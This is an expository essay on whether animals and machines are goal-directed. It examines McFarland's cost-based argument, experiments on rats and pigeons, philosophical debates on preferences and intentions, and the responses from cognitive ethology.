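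That point can show what the bird is minimizing. Suppose the standard option gives a piece of food after either 2 or 18 seconds, with both waits equally likely. A starling that minimizes its average wait should value this option the same as a fixed wait of 10 seconds. But the bird might average the rates at which it gets food, which are 1/2 and 1/18 of a piece per second. Their average is 5/18, the same rate as a fixed wait of 3.6 seconds. If the adjustable wait settles near 3.6 seconds, the researcher can reject the hypothesis that the bird minimizes its average wait. By repeating the procedure with other waits and amounts of food, she can work out the shape of the cost function.

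Some cost function will fit almost anything an animal does. If a researcher assigns a cost of 0 to whatever the animal did and 1 to everything else, the animal has minimized its costs perfectly, but the function is useless because it doesn't predict the next choice. A useful function has to be simple enough that some behavior could contradict it, and it has to predict choices that the researcher did not use to construct it.

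Apparently inconsistent choices don't necessarily defeat the method. For example, a pigeon might choose 1 grain after 2 seconds over 3 grains after 8 seconds, but choose the 3 grains when both delays are 10 seconds longer. *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* (2014), the philosopher David Spurrett's survey of theories about how agents value their options, discusses this kind of reversal. Economists tend to treat such reversals as a defect, because someone could exploit them by selling the agent a series of trades that leaves it with nothing. Behavioral psychologists accept them, and calculate the value of each option by dividing the size of the reward by its delay. The small and large rewards are then worth 0.5 and 0.375 at the shorter delays, and about 0.08 and 0.17 at the longer ones, so a single function predicts both choices.

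Even if a function passes all these tests, the animal might be choosing by a rule of thumb that gives nearly the same results. Such a rule can be as hard to confirm as the calculation it would replace. *Foraging in the Barbary Dove* (Wynne, 1986) tested two rules of thumb with doves that could feed from either of two sources, each of which made food available again some time after it had last delivered food. The study found no support for one rule, and the other was hard to assess.

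Forbes and Beer (2024), in *Minimal Modeling for Cognitive Ecologists*, avoided this difficulty by studying simulated animals whose every part they could inspect. Each animal lived on a line with some food and one predator. It had three sensors, for food, the predator and its own energy store, and a network of three artificial neurons determined how it moved. Forbes and Beer used a program that imitates natural selection to adjust 24 numbers, including the strengths of the network's connections, and scored each animal mainly on how long it survived, with a small bonus for reproducing. As the animals improved, the program made food scarcer.

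In 70 of 100 runs, evolution produced animals that could cope at every level of food, and 19 runs tied for the highest score. To see how the animals from these 19 runs traded food against danger, Forbes and Beer calculated which way each would move if its sensor readings stayed fixed, and repeated this for other readings. All 19 found the predator and stayed a certain distance from it while they searched for food. When they detected food, they sped up, which gave them a little time to eat before the predator caught up.

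Inside the networks, however, Forbes and Beer found no mechanism that all 19 animals shared. After each trial, the program calculated the score that shaped the animals, but the animals had no sensor for that score. A biologist who could only watch them would have good reason to credit all 19 with much the same cost function, but would learn little from it about how any one of them worked. Forbes and Beer did not intend their animals to represent a real species, and networks of three neurons are very small. Still, the example shows that similar trade-offs do not require similar mechanisms.

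### Sugar, salt and electric current

If an animal compares the values of its options, something in its brain should correspond to those values. The psychologists Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover looked for it in rats that would press a lever repeatedly for electrical stimulation of the lateral hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain. This stimulation is convenient for experiments because the rat never gets full and the researcher can control the strength of the reward precisely.

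Shizgal (1997), in *Neural basis of utility estimation*, describes how he and his colleagues fitted rats with an electrode, a tube into the mouth and another into the stomach. The rats had to choose between a burst of stimulation and a highly concentrated sugar solution delivered to the mouth. They chose the sugar when the stimulation was weak, but switched to the stimulation when the researchers raised its frequency.

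This shows that the two rewards compete. *Competition and summation between rewarding effects of sucrose and lateral hypothalamic-stimulation* (Conover and Shizgal, 1994) tested whether they also add up. Rats chose between a fixed reward, either sugar alone or sugar combined with stimulation, and stimulation that varied from trial to trial. Suppose the sugar is worth 3 units to the rat and the added stimulation 2. If the rat values both on one scale, it should give up the combination only for stimulation worth more than 5. According to Spurrett, the rats valued combined rewards at approximately the sum of their parts.

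*Effects of sodium depletion on competition and summation* (1994) describes rats that were short of sodium and chose between stimulation and a salty taste. Conover and Shizgal (1994), in *Differential-effects of postingestive feedback on the reward value of sucrose*, compared how the contents of the gut affected the value of sugar and of stimulation. Shizgal and Conover (1996), in *On the neural computation of utility*, conclude from this work that a shortage of sodium or a gut full of energy-rich liquid can change the value of a taste without changing the value of the stimulation much.

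Being full can also make sugar less attractive without changing how attractive salt is. Shizgal and Conover infer that needs adjust the value of each taste separately, before the brain puts the values on a common scale. The pigeon's choice rule has the same structure, because thirst affects only the index for drinking and the bird then compares the indices.

The brain may encode the common value in the total firing rate of a group of neurons. This would explain how an electrode can imitate a reward. Sugar normally makes scattered neurons fire at different times, whereas an electrode makes a cluster of neighboring neurons fire together. The two patterns would still signal the same value if their total firing rates were equal.

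Spurrett distinguishes two kinds of currency. An *ultimate* currency is any scale that fits the pattern of an animal's choices or their contribution to its fitness. A *proximal* currency consists of states inside the animal that carry information about value, which the animal uses to select its actions. An animal's behavior can fit an ultimate currency perfectly even if the animal has no proximal one. For example, giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they come across, including other sea slugs, but do not eat their own eggs while laying them. Sparing the eggs is obviously good for their fitness, but it happens because a hormone released during laying inhibits movements of the mouth, and nothing in this mechanism represents the value of an egg.

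Shizgal and Conover argue that an animal could not choose in an orderly way unless it represented the utilities of all its options on a single dimension. That seems too strong, given how much order a hormone can produce. Their experiments are more persuasive, because a hormone that blocks one activity would not explain why a rat gives up sugar for current at a certain strength, or why it values the two together at about their sum. But they infer this representation from the rats' choices, and some other mechanism that added the effects of taste and current could produce the same choices.

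Spurrett also mentions an older argument for a proximal currency, which he attributes to McFarland and Sibly among others. An animal's many needs have to compete for control of the same muscles, and this bottleneck makes a single scale of value more likely, though not necessary. The sea slug's two possible uses of its mouth also conflict at a bottleneck, but the hormone resolves the conflict without such a scale.

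### Preferences without beliefs

Spurrett thinks that many animals, probably including some insects, represent values. In *The Descent of Preferences* (2018), he uses "preference" for an inner state that represents the expected value of an action or situation. In economics, by contrast, a preference can be just a pattern in what someone chooses. Preferences in Spurrett's sense also require less than desires do, since they need not be conscious or represent a goal. An animal may have them for some of its choices and not others. For example, it might rank foods in detail but use some other means to switch between feeding and other activities.

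He argues from efficiency. Every action has several kinds of cost, such as energy, time, danger and lost opportunities, and its benefits are just as varied. An animal needs some way to choose among its many possible actions as its condition and surroundings change. Ranking the actions by expected value would do this, and natural selection should favor the ability if its benefits exceed the costs of building and running it.

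Spurrett, in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, argues that preferences could have evolved before anything like belief. His evidence is model-free reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program starts with a policy, which may be random, for choosing an action in each situation. After acting, the program compares the reward it received with the reward it expected and uses the difference to adjust the policy. Over many trials it can come close to the best possible choices. It ranks actions as better or worse in each situation but has no model of what leads to what, so Spurrett considers it proof that preferences can be useful without stored beliefs about the world. He adds that midbrain dopamine neurons also seem to signal the difference between expected and actual reward.

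Spurrett warns against relying too much on this example. A chess program of this kind receives the exact position of every piece, so it never has to tell a bishop from a pawn by looking, and it usually has no body to control. He therefore adds an argument from anatomy. Animals use the same parts for incompatible activities, as a pigeon does with its beak, so they have to set priorities whether or not they have any beliefs. An animal with a separate part for every activity, like a Swiss Army knife, could do everything at once, but the parts would soon get in one another's way.

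The philosopher Kim Sterelny is much more skeptical. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) sets out and criticizes the argument of his book *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003). Sterelny holds that belief-like states evolved because the outside world is often misleading. A cuckoo's egg can look like a reed warbler's own, so the warbler does better if it combines several clues, including whether it has recently seen a cuckoo near the nest. By contrast, the parts of an animal's body all depend on its survival and gain nothing by deceiving one another, so selection should make internal signals such as thirst clear and reliable. Sterelny asks what an animal would gain by acting on preferences about drinks when it could act on thirst. If thirst conflicts with another drive, a "built-in motivational hierarchy" can determine which prevails.

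Spurrett replies that the body is less transparent than this. Parasites may manipulate an animal's internal signals, and even its own genes do not always benefit from the same outcomes. Signals can also be ambiguous without being manipulated. Artificial sweeteners activate receptors whose function is to detect digestible sugar. On a human face, cold receptors outnumber warm ones by about 8 to 1 on the nose and 4 to 1 on the cheeks, while the lips have almost none, so the brain has to combine many readings to tell whether the person should seek warmth. Even an animal that knew all its needs exactly would have to decide which to attend to.

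This last point seems the strongest, because an animal would still have to decide between needs even if Sterelny is right about the signals. The problems with receptors show that a drive may need a good deal of processing, but the result could still be a drive. A fixed hierarchy handles decisions between needs badly, as in the case of the thirst-first pigeon. It also can't explain why the rats' choice between sugar and stimulation changed with the strength of the current. But drives that vary in strength and suppress one another can produce trade-offs without a hierarchy, as in Marshall and colleagues' simulated animal. It is unclear whether the strength of such a drive already counts as a represented value. By Spurrett's definition, it would if it carried information about the value of acting and the animal used that information to choose.

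The two philosophers also mean partly different things by "preference". Sterelny means a state that represents a goal and can be used in reasoning about how to reach it. He thinks humans and their close relatives have such states, and perhaps a few other species do, but that much behavior, even in humans, doesn't depend on them. He grants that they have advantages, such as helping an animal cope with needs that are new to its species. Spurrett requires only that preferences rank actions. It is quite possible that few animals represent goals, as Sterelny thinks, and that many represent values, as Spurrett thinks.

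### What could be inside the pigeon

Even if a cost function perfectly fits a pigeon's eating and drinking, the pigeon's brain may represent neither the values nor the outcomes of its actions. Dehydration might excite the circuits for drinking and suppress those for feeding, and natural selection could have set the strength of each effect.

Alternatively, the pigeon's brain may represent the value of drinking now and the value of feeding now, and the bird does whichever has the higher value. These values change with its needs and with experience, but they contain no information about what drinking leads to. A bird like this would have preferences in Spurrett's sense but no goal.

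Alternatively, the pigeon may represent the outcome itself, such as water in its crop, and drink because it expects drinking to produce that outcome. The pigeon is goal-directed in the strict sense only in this case. To tell whether an animal is guided by stored values or represented outcomes, an experimenter has to make an outcome unattractive after the animal has learned how to get it, and then see whether the animal still tries to get it.

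## The argument that few systems are goal-directed

McFarland did not think that many animals or machines are guided by a represented outcome. He argued for this in *The Teleological Imperative*, his second chapter in the collection that Montefiore and Noble edited in 1989, in *Animals as cost-based robots* (1992), and in his 1993 book with Bösser. Laid out step by step, the argument goes like this:

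1. An animal has many needs, and whatever it does about one of them affects the others.
2. Natural selection favors animals that keep the total cost to their fitness low.
3. To keep the total low, an animal has to trade its needs off against one another, giving none absolute priority.
4. In a goal-directed system, a represented end state controls behavior until the system reaches it.
5. A system under the control of one end state cannot trade off its other costs, so selection disfavors it.
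6. An animal that only did whatever lowered its costs fastest would behave as real animals do, without representing any end state.
7. Nobody should attribute more to an animal than it takes to explain its behavior.
8. People see goals everywhere because selection built them to think that way, so an animal's seeming to have a goal is no evidence that it has one.

Steps 1 to 5 concern what selection would produce, and steps 6 and 7 concern what a biologist has reason to believe. Step 8 explains why the conclusion seems so implausible. A critic who refutes one of these parts still has to answer the others.

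### Trade-offs and represented goals

A controller that pursues one end state and ignores everything else until it gets there does badly, as the pigeon did when it drank until its thirst was gone before eating. McFarland's *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* gives the example of a robot night watchman, which must watch for intruders but also save enough power to work another day.

Suppose this robot has five corridors to inspect before it returns to its charging dock. Each corridor it skips costs the owner an average of 5 units in thefts, and running out of power on the way costs 100. Each corridor is farther from the dock than the last, so inspecting them adds 1, 2, 4, 10 and 25 percentage points, in that order, to the chance of running out of power. The expected costs of inspecting them are therefore 1, 2, 4, 10 and 25 units.

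A robot that locks onto the goal of finishing its round inspects all five corridors, at an expected cost of 42. A cost-based robot inspects the next corridor only if this costs less than skipping it. It turns back after the third corridor, with a total cost of 17: 7 for the risk it has taken and 5 for each of the two corridors it skipped. If such robots reproduced, selection would soon eliminate the kind that locks onto the goal.

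Another robot might store two end states as goals, having inspected every corridor and being back on its dock. At the end of each corridor, it works out the expected cost of pursuing each goal for the length of one more corridor, and pursues the one with the lower cost. After the third corridor, going on would cost 10 and turning back would cost 5, so it turns back. It makes the same choices as the cost-based robot throughout, and its expected cost is also 17. A pigeon could likewise represent having more water in its crop and having more grain there, work out how fast moving toward each would lower its costs, and arrive at the same two indices as a bird with no goals.

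This shows that step 5 is not true in general. The locked robot does badly because it never reconsiders its goal, but a controller can represent goals and still reconsider them. Selection acts on what an animal does and on the resources its brain needs to grow and run. If two animals behave identically, selection can favor the one that doesn't represent goals only because its brain needs fewer resources.

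McFarland took this consideration seriously. In *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*, he says that nobody would buy a robot that did not pay for itself, and he applies the same standard to animals. But the extra machinery can pay for itself. The cheapest way to build the cost-based robot is to make it turn back when its battery falls to a certain level, which it reaches at the end of the third corridor. If the owner moves the dock next to the fifth corridor, this robot still turns back after the third until somebody changes the setting. A robot that calculates its risks from the dock's stored position needs only the new position, and can inspect the remaining corridors that same night. Steps 1 to 5 do not establish how often an animal meets a change of this kind, which depends on how it lives.

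Sticking to a goal for a while isn't necessarily a mistake either. Suppose the robot with two goals reconsiders only after every second corridor. It inspects the first two, calculates that the next two would add 14 units of risk and save only 10 in thefts, and goes home at a total cost of 18, which is 1 more than the minimum. If stopping to reconsider uses power worth 1 unit each time, this robot's two decisions bring its total to 20, compared with 21 for a robot that reconsiders at every corridor and so makes four. Reconsidering less often is the better policy whenever each decision costs more than half a unit. For the pigeon, too, staying with one activity until it was finished became the best policy once the cost of switching was high enough.

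*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) proposes that real brains work somewhat like this. It divides goal-driven behavior into two phases, selecting a goal and pursuing it, and suggests that the brain values things quite differently in each. If that is right, McFarland's picture of a goal that takes over is partly correct for the second phase, but the animal has already weighed its options in the first. The model shows that a theory of represented goals can include trade-offs, but it is a hypothesis about how brains are organized, so it cannot show that animals do choose goals by cost.

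McFarland could save step 5 by defining a system as goal-directed only when its goal has absolute priority. The robot with two goals would then not be goal-directed, and it would still be true that selection disfavors goal-directed animals. But this would show only that few animals give a goal absolute priority. It would leave open whether animals represent outcomes and use those representations in deciding what to do, which is what his opponents wanted to know. His definition in *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* requires only that a representation of the goal inform behavior, and the robot with two goals meets that requirement.

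The trade-off argument works against one design, in animals and machines with several needs. It does not apply to a guided missile, which has no other needs. It is also weak against very short actions. Reaching for a cup commits a person for less than a second, and hardly anything else can become urgent in that time.

### Explaining the same behavior with less

A biologist can explain the pigeon's drinking at the pond with two deficits, two weights and two rates. Adding a represented state of having enough water would not change her predictions, so she has no reason to add it. This parsimony argument is a good one in the pigeon's case.

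When a simpler explanation accounts for a bird's behavior, an observer has a reason not to assert that the bird has a goal, but much less reason to deny it. The bird's brain may well contain more than the simplest explanation requires, because evolution modifies what is already there and often leaves complicated arrangements behind.

The argument also depends on which behavior is being explained. A robot vacuum cleaner that drives toward a lamp on its dock needs no map as long as it can see the lamp. But suppose the owner of a ten-room house keeps moving the dock and telling the robot which room it is in, and the robot reaches it from any room. Without a map, the robot would need a rule for which door to take from each of the nine other rooms for each of the ten possible dock locations, or 90 rules in all. With a map, it needs a list of the doors between rooms, one stored destination and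 a procedure for finding a route, so the represented goal is the simpler explanation in this case.

To compute its distance from the dock when the dock is out of sight, the machine has to store the dock's position. It therefore represents that position even if all it does is lower a cost, namely its distance from the dock. The cost function describes what the machine uses the stored position for.

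Defenders of research on animal minds made a similar complaint about how their critics used parsimony. Bekoff and Allen (1997), in *Cognitive Ethology*, object that the field's harshest critics dismiss the possibility that a cognitive explanation could be more parsimonious. They count McFarland among these critics. Bekoff (1995), in *Cognitive Ethology and the Explanation of Nonhuman Animal Behavior*, adds that researchers who apply parsimony to one case at a time can miss an explanation that makes sense of a large body of data. The philosopher Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, agrees with the skeptics that attributions of belief and desire are unjustified unless they explain behavior. But he thinks that no single episode can be interpreted, and that researchers have to look at how an animal responds to whole classes of sensory input. Similarly, a simple rule can explain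 any one of the robot's trips to the dock, but explaining many trips from different rooms requires more and more rules.

According to *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, reasoning backward from an active goal to an action is more tractable than working forward from every available action to its possible results. An animal working forward with four possible moves at each of ten steps would have to consider 4^10, or 1,048,576, sequences. If only a few situations lead directly to the goal, and only a few lead to those, starting from the goal eliminates most of these sequences. A cost-based animal avoids this problem only if it can act on its present deficits without looking ahead, as the pigeon can.

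If the animal does have to look ahead, the cost account needs some of the same machinery as the goal account. St Johnston raised a version of this problem in his Times Higher Education review, where he asked how a robot that chooses by utility could assess the consequences of behaviors with emergent functionality. Roboticists use this term when several simple behaviors together produce a useful result that none produces alone. A designer can work out the results in advance and build in the right weights, but a robot that has to work them out for itself must predict outcomes, which is close to representing them.

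McFarland was partly comparing two different kinds of thing. A represented goal is part of a mechanism, whereas one cost function can fit animals with quite different mechanisms, as it did with Forbes and Beer's simulated animals. Finding the cost function therefore does not identify the mechanism that is supposed to be simpler. McFarland and Bösser judged intelligence by outcome alone, which is sensible for robots, but anyone who does so needs some other basis for claiming that animals lack goals.

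### Seeing goals where there may be none

Okasha reports McFarland's view that natural selection has programmed people with the delusion that their own and others' actions are goal-directed. Bekoff cites a more tentative passage from the same year, in which McFarland wonders whether selection has designed people to assume that deceitful acts are intentional. This idea is plausible, because someone who treats a cheat as acting deliberately will watch him, avoid him or retaliate, and these responses may be useful whether or not the cheat intended to deceive.

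Such a tendency could be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose that running from a rustle in the grass does 1 unit of harm, and that staying put when the rustle is a hunting leopard does 100. Running is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a leopard is above 1%. Someone who runs when the chance is 2% will be mistaken 49 times out of 50. Selection could therefore make people far too ready to see a purpose behind a noise or a movement.

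According to Okasha, many psychological studies suggest that people do have an inbuilt bias of this sort and tend, from a young age, to see intention and purpose where there is none. In 1989 there was less evidence for the claim. Bekoff and Allen complain that the entomologist John Kennedy, who made a similar claim in 1992, offered no data for a genetic disposition to think of animals as people. Bekoff asks of both men's claims, "how are we to know?" and treats them as empirical questions that need detailed study.

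Even if people evolved a bias towards seeing goals, that doesn't show that animals have none. The bias could be useful whether or not they do, because treating a leopard as though it wanted to eat you predicts its movements well, even if it only follows a rule for chasing and doesn't represent its meal. The evolutionary explanation undermines one reason for believing in goals, that they seem obvious, but doesn't weaken the others.

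The illusion claim therefore depends on the other strands of the argument, because it explains why people would be mistaken about goals but doesn't show that they are. Bekoff and Allen quote McFarland as saying that a scientist's hunch is acceptable if it leads to a theory that evidence could reject, and that the study of animal cognition had not got that far. For the illusion claim to meet the same standard, McFarland would have to say what people would do differently if their sense of goals were accurate.

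### The Oxford debate

The seminars that led to *Goals, No-Goals and Own Goals* took place at Balliol College. In *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour*, Noble (2022) recalls that he, a physiologist, and the philosopher Montefiore were mostly on one side, and McFarland and the philosopher Kathy Wilkes were on the other. Each contributor to the book wrote an opening chapter, read the others' drafts and then wrote a second chapter, so McFarland's colleagues could reply to him at length. Only McFarland wrote a third, *Swan Song of a Phoenix*, which Montefiore and Noble describe as more the start of the next round than a summing-up.

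Montefiore took the position most directly opposed to McFarland's. He argued that nobody can explain what it is to use language meaningfully without the concepts of goal-directed and intentional behavior. Montefiore and Noble illustrated this with the first sentence of their introduction, which states what the volume is intended to do. A parrot can produce the sounds of "the bank is closed", but a person who says it normally means her listener to learn something, and the listener relies on that. McFarland's chapters were also intentional uses of language, since he wrote them to persuade people.

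McFarland can answer with the illusion claim. People may be unable to do without the concept of intention because natural selection shaped them to think with it, and a concept can be unavoidable and still misdescribe the world. This is a good reply to anyone who argues from how natural it is to talk of intentions, but a weaker one to Montefiore, whose point was about what makes a string of words an assertion. If he was right, even the sentence "goals are an illusion" means something only because people use it with intentions. But his argument covers only creatures with language, so it doesn't apply to pigeons, and it doesn't identify what a physiologist should look for in a speaker's brain.

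Noble argued that intentions are not causes of neural events, although intentionality is responsible for what people do. This idea went back to a 1967 exchange with the philosopher Charles Taylor, who had defended explanations in terms of purposes. Noble had objected that Taylor's account seemed to require differences in behavior with no corresponding difference in the nervous system. Taylor replied that it did not. A physiologist might record a neural event for every action in a series, and yet only the series of actions might form a pattern that explains anything.

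For example, a woman might go to the bank on foot on Monday, by bicycle on Tuesday and by bus on Wednesday. Her nerves and muscles do different things each day, and a complete record of them might show nothing in common. The pattern appears only when someone describes all three as trips to the bank. On this view, her intention belongs to a different description of what is happening than the one in terms of nerves and muscles. It is not an extra event that acts on her nerves the way a nerve impulse makes a muscle contract.

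Noble says that Wilkes agreed with him on this. He understood McFarland to hold that intentions are feelings people have, which need not affect how they behave. Noble and McFarland could therefore agree that intentions do not act on nerves, but they disagreed about whether intentions can still explain anything. Bennett supports Noble, arguing that attributions of belief and desire can explain behavior without supplying causes for events that have no physical causes.

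Noble gives the example of the squid's giant nerve fiber, which lets it escape predators by jet propulsion. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley shared a Nobel Prize for describing mathematically how an impulse travels along this fiber. The zoologist J. Z. Young, who had discovered it, remarked that this was a bit like giving a prize to the typewriter instead of the author. Their equations explain why thick fibers conduct quickly, but a biologist has to mention escape to explain why the squid has such a thick one. The example is a good reason to keep purposes in biology, but it doesn't show that the squid represents escaping, because the purpose here comes from natural selection. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, distinguishes a true goal, which the agent represents and which regulates its behavior, from the mere function of a behavior, for which neither is true.

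Wilkes asked what a science of behavior could do without. Gallagher (2024) goes through Wilkes's two chapters in detail in *Intentions and Representations*. Wilkes was happy to keep intentions in everyday explanation. If Flora flounces out of a party, an account of her neurons won't give the other guests the explanation they want. But Wilkes thought scientific explanations would mostly be better without intentions or goal representations. To defend these concepts, someone would have to find behavior that science could not explain without them, or could explain only very clumsily.

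She illustrated the point with a story about an advertisement claiming that every car already contains a fuel-saving device. Customers who send in their money receive a list of tips, such as accelerating gently and turning off the air conditioner. The tips work, but no part of the car is a fuel-saver. An animal might likewise "have the goal" of saving energy through many habits, without representing that goal. She also doubted that anyone could count intentions. John Wilkes Booth intended to kill Lincoln, so presumably he also intended to shoot him, fire a gun, pull the trigger and crook his finger, and it is hard to say how many inner states that makes.

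Wilkes allowed one exception. A person who decides today to go to the bank tomorrow may write it in a diary, and the entry can guide her only if she understands it. Wilkes thought that remembering the decision was not importantly different from writing it down, and that no adequate explanation of the trip could leave out the earlier deliberation. Because this kind of case meets her own test, she accepted goal representations where someone has deliberated explicitly, in advance and in words. She remained agnostic about all other behavior, including most of what people do. Her position on animals was close to McFarland's, but on her view he could not deny that some human behavior is goal-directed.

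The philosopher Daniel Dennett did not attend the seminars but wrote two chapters for the book. In *Cognitive Ethology*, Dennett (1989) argues that the study of animal behavior could inform research in artificial intelligence. His best-known contribution to the wider question is the intentional stance, which means predicting what something will do by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Okasha explains that Dennett saw no sharp line between having such states and behaving as if one did. For Dennett, the useful question is whether the stance leads to testable hypotheses. In his reply to Wilkes, which Gallagher quotes, he distinguished explanations that use this stance from those that describe a thing's physical make-up or its design, and saw no reason why science could not use all three.

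McFarland answers Dennett in *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs*. He calls views like Dennett's functionalist, because they credit a system with beliefs that exist only in the way the whole system works. A realist, in his terms, requires a state that one could identify apart from its role in the system. He reviewed experiments and observations on animals, including dogs that seemed to be teaching their pups, and found each time that a functionalist account was enough. The teacher behaves as if it wants the pup to learn, but he thought it was still unknown whether anything in the teacher represents the pup's having learned. Dennett would not have found that question very interesting, but whether the teacher is goal-directed in the strict sense depends on the answer.

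### How much McFarland denied

Okasha and Noble give different accounts of what McFarland believed in 1989. Okasha thinks McFarland denied that even humans are goal-directed, apparently because he did not believe in mental representation at all. In Okasha's reading, McFarland saw no way to reconcile everyday talk of beliefs and desires with the facts of neuroscience. Okasha compares him to the philosopher Paul Churchland, whose *eliminative materialism* predicts that neuroscience will replace such talk instead of explaining it. If this was McFarland's reason, he did not need the trade-off argument, because a creature with no representations has no represented goals, whether or not such goals would serve it well.

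A passage in Gallagher counts against reading McFarland as rejecting all mental representation. In 1989, McFarland discussed experiments by the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson on rats that had learned to press a lever for food. He concluded that a rat "makes use of declarative representations" when it evaluates the likely consequences of its behavior. By this he meant proposition-like representations that the rat can use in a practical inference. McFarland nevertheless denied that the rats were goal-directed. Gallagher finds this combination of views curious and takes Wilkes to have rejected it, because Wilkes thought that such evaluation, if rats were capable of it, would already involve goals.

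The trade-off argument makes the combination easier to understand. A rat could represent the food that a lever press would bring and compare its value with that of doing something else. The food would then be one item in a calculation of costs, rather than controlling the rat's behavior right up to the moment the rat obtained it. The rat would have no goal by the demanding standard of step 4, but it would have one by the ordinary strict standard, because a represented outcome helps to guide its behavior. The same is true of the robot with two goals. If McFarland's interpretation of the experiments was correct, he had accepted a counterexample to his own conclusion but classified it as something else.

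Okasha's reading also makes the illusion claim hard to state, because a delusion is normally a false belief, and a false belief is a kind of representation. An eliminativist could say that selection has given people only a disposition to talk about goals, but then it is unclear in what sense they are wrong. Still, the trade-off reading gives no reason to call *human* goal-directedness a delusion, when people obviously can keep several ends in mind and weigh them up. Okasha's explanation may be right about this part of McFarland's view, or McFarland may have held two positions that did not fit together very well.

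His later work is more cautious than his position in the Oxford debate. According to the publisher's description, he questioned the need for goals and intentions "at least in the scientific study of animal behaviour", while Okasha reports that he extended his denial of goals to people. By 1993, he and Bösser were arguing that few systems are goal-directed in the strict sense, which allows that some are. Two years later, he and Lanz set out what a representation is and what makes one explicit, which suggests he accepted that some exist. *Guilty Robots, Happy Dogs* treats goal-directed systems as a distinct kind among the systems that reach an end state.

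The 2008 book also moves the argument from what selection would allow to what the evidence can establish. McFarland contrasts two models of how an animal compromises between its needs. In the *hedonic* model, it combines feelings of pleasure and displeasure and acts to get the best balance. In the *automaton* model, it adjusts automatically. Something is maximized in both models, but the animal explicitly represents it only in the hedonic one.

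The physiologist Michel Cabanac tried to show that people use the hedonic method. He paid them to endure discomfort and charged them for sandwiches that they liked to different degrees, and inferred from their trade-offs that they were consciously comparing pleasures. McFarland was not sure that they had to be conscious of anything, even with money involved, because a process outside awareness could produce the same choices. He likewise thought that nobody yet had the evidence to say whether his own dog, Border, had explicit beliefs or feelings.

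## How cognitive ethologists replied

Cognitive ethologists, who study animal minds in conditions close to those the animals evolved in, were more hopeful than McFarland about finding out whether animals have beliefs. They claim that states resembling beliefs and desires best explain some animal behavior, and that fieldwork can help show which animals have such states.

The zoologist Donald Griffin, known for his work on echolocation in bats, started cognitive ethology with *The Question of Animal Awareness* (1976). Jamieson and Bekoff (1993) note in *On Aims and Methods of Cognitive Ethology* that the term "cognitive ethology" occurs only twice in the book's first edition, both times in the last four pages. Veit (2025), in *Donald Griffin, cognitive ethology, and animal life histories*, emphasizes that Griffin aimed to study minds as an ethologist would, by asking what they evolved to do.

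Griffin mainly wanted to know whether animals are conscious, which is a different question from whether they have goals. A pigeon might feel thirsty without representing the state of having had enough, and a vacuum cleaner with a map represents its dock without feeling anything. Jamieson and Bekoff credit Griffin with motivating research in a neglected area, but they reject his picture of the mind as something hidden behind behavior. They also see a problem with his appeals to novel and flexible behavior. If a noncognitive process can fully explain what an animal did, that is the reasonable explanation to accept. Otherwise, Griffin's critics reply that the cognitive explanation is only a placeholder for the real one, which nobody has found yet.

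Jamieson and Bekoff distinguish weak from strong cognitive ethology. In the weak kind, researchers use words like "want" to explain behavior but not to describe it. They might record that a bird dragged its wing across the sand, and then explain that it did so because it wanted to lead a fox away. In the strong kind, which Jamieson and Bekoff prefer, researchers may also record that the bird tried to lead the fox away. Such a record would be of little use against McFarland, because it already contains the conclusion he disputed.

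### Dennett's proposal and Bennett's test

Dennett (1983), in *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology*, recommended his intentional stance to ethologists as an interim way of describing animals. He thought they needed a language that was free of behaviorist restrictions but did not commit them too early to a particular model of how the brain processes information. His main example was the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. If one monkey, Tom, calls and another, Sam, runs into the trees, Tom may have called by reflex, or because he wanted Sam to run into the trees, or because he wanted Sam to believe there was a leopard. McFarland's question about goals already arises in choosing between the first two explanations.

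The journal printed Dennett's paper with replies from other researchers, including McFarland's two-page *Intentions as goads*. McFarland cited work on whether body weight has a set point or a settling point, according to the reference list that accompanies Roitblat's *Intentions and adaptations* (1983) and the other replies. If weight has a set point, the body contains a standard for the right weight and corrects departures from it. If it has only a settling point, an animal that gains weight uses more energy, and its weight levels off when energy use matches intake. A lake similarly settles at the level where outflow matches inflow, though nothing in the lake represents that level. If weight has only a settling point, an observer who saw just the steady weight could easily conclude, wrongly, that the animal has a target weight.

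The philosopher Jonathan Bennett sympathized with the aim of Dennett's paper but thought the paper would do more harm than good. Dennett had suggested that ethologists collect anecdotes in large numbers and set traps to provoke revealing behavior. In *Cognitive ethology: Theory or poetry?* (1983), Bennett objected that ethologists who followed this advice still wouldn't know which observations would count as evidence of a desire, or why.

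Bennett proposed a test for whether a goal helps explain an animal's behavior. Suppose an animal makes certain movements whenever it smells a certain chemical. The smell usually means that a leopard is near, and the movements usually take the animal to safety. If the link between smell and movement explains everything the animal does, saying that it avoids leopards adds nothing. To check, an experimenter should sometimes give the animal other evidence of a leopard, such as a sound, and sometimes create situations where it needs a different way of escaping. If the animal still does something suitable, either at once or after a chance to learn, "it avoids leopards" covers cases that the original link does not. Bennett thought it irrelevant whether the link was inborn or learned. He also thought that the research published by 1983 contained little convincing evidence of intentionality in animals,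 because the researchers did not know which regularities to look for.

### Bekoff and Allen's answer to McFarland

Bekoff and Allen divided commentators on cognitive ethology into slayers, skeptics and proponents. Slayers deny that the field could ever succeed, skeptics are more open-minded, and proponents think it has succeeded in places. They counted McFarland as a slayer, quoting his complaint in *Problems of Animal Behaviour* (1989) that the field had no refutable theory. Bekoff and Allen answered that the book's chapter on cognition contains very few references to recent work. They also pointed out that McFarland had criticized another ethologist, Patrick Colgan, for treating the same subject poorly and giving no good examples of animal cognition.

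This is a fair criticism of how McFarland reached his verdict. If he had not looked at much of the recent work, he was in a weak position to say that it contained no refutable theory. But he might still have been right, and to show otherwise Bekoff and Allen needed to name such a theory and say what would refute it. They come closest when they quote Carolyn Ristau, who studied shorebirds and found that the cognitive approach led her to experiments she would not otherwise have thought of. That is a good reason to let researchers use the approach, although a mistaken idea can also lead to good experiments. Bekoff and Allen even suggest something McFarland could have agreed with, that the lack of an integrative theory may be why many people dismiss the field's explanations while accepting evolutionary ones that are often just as tenuous.

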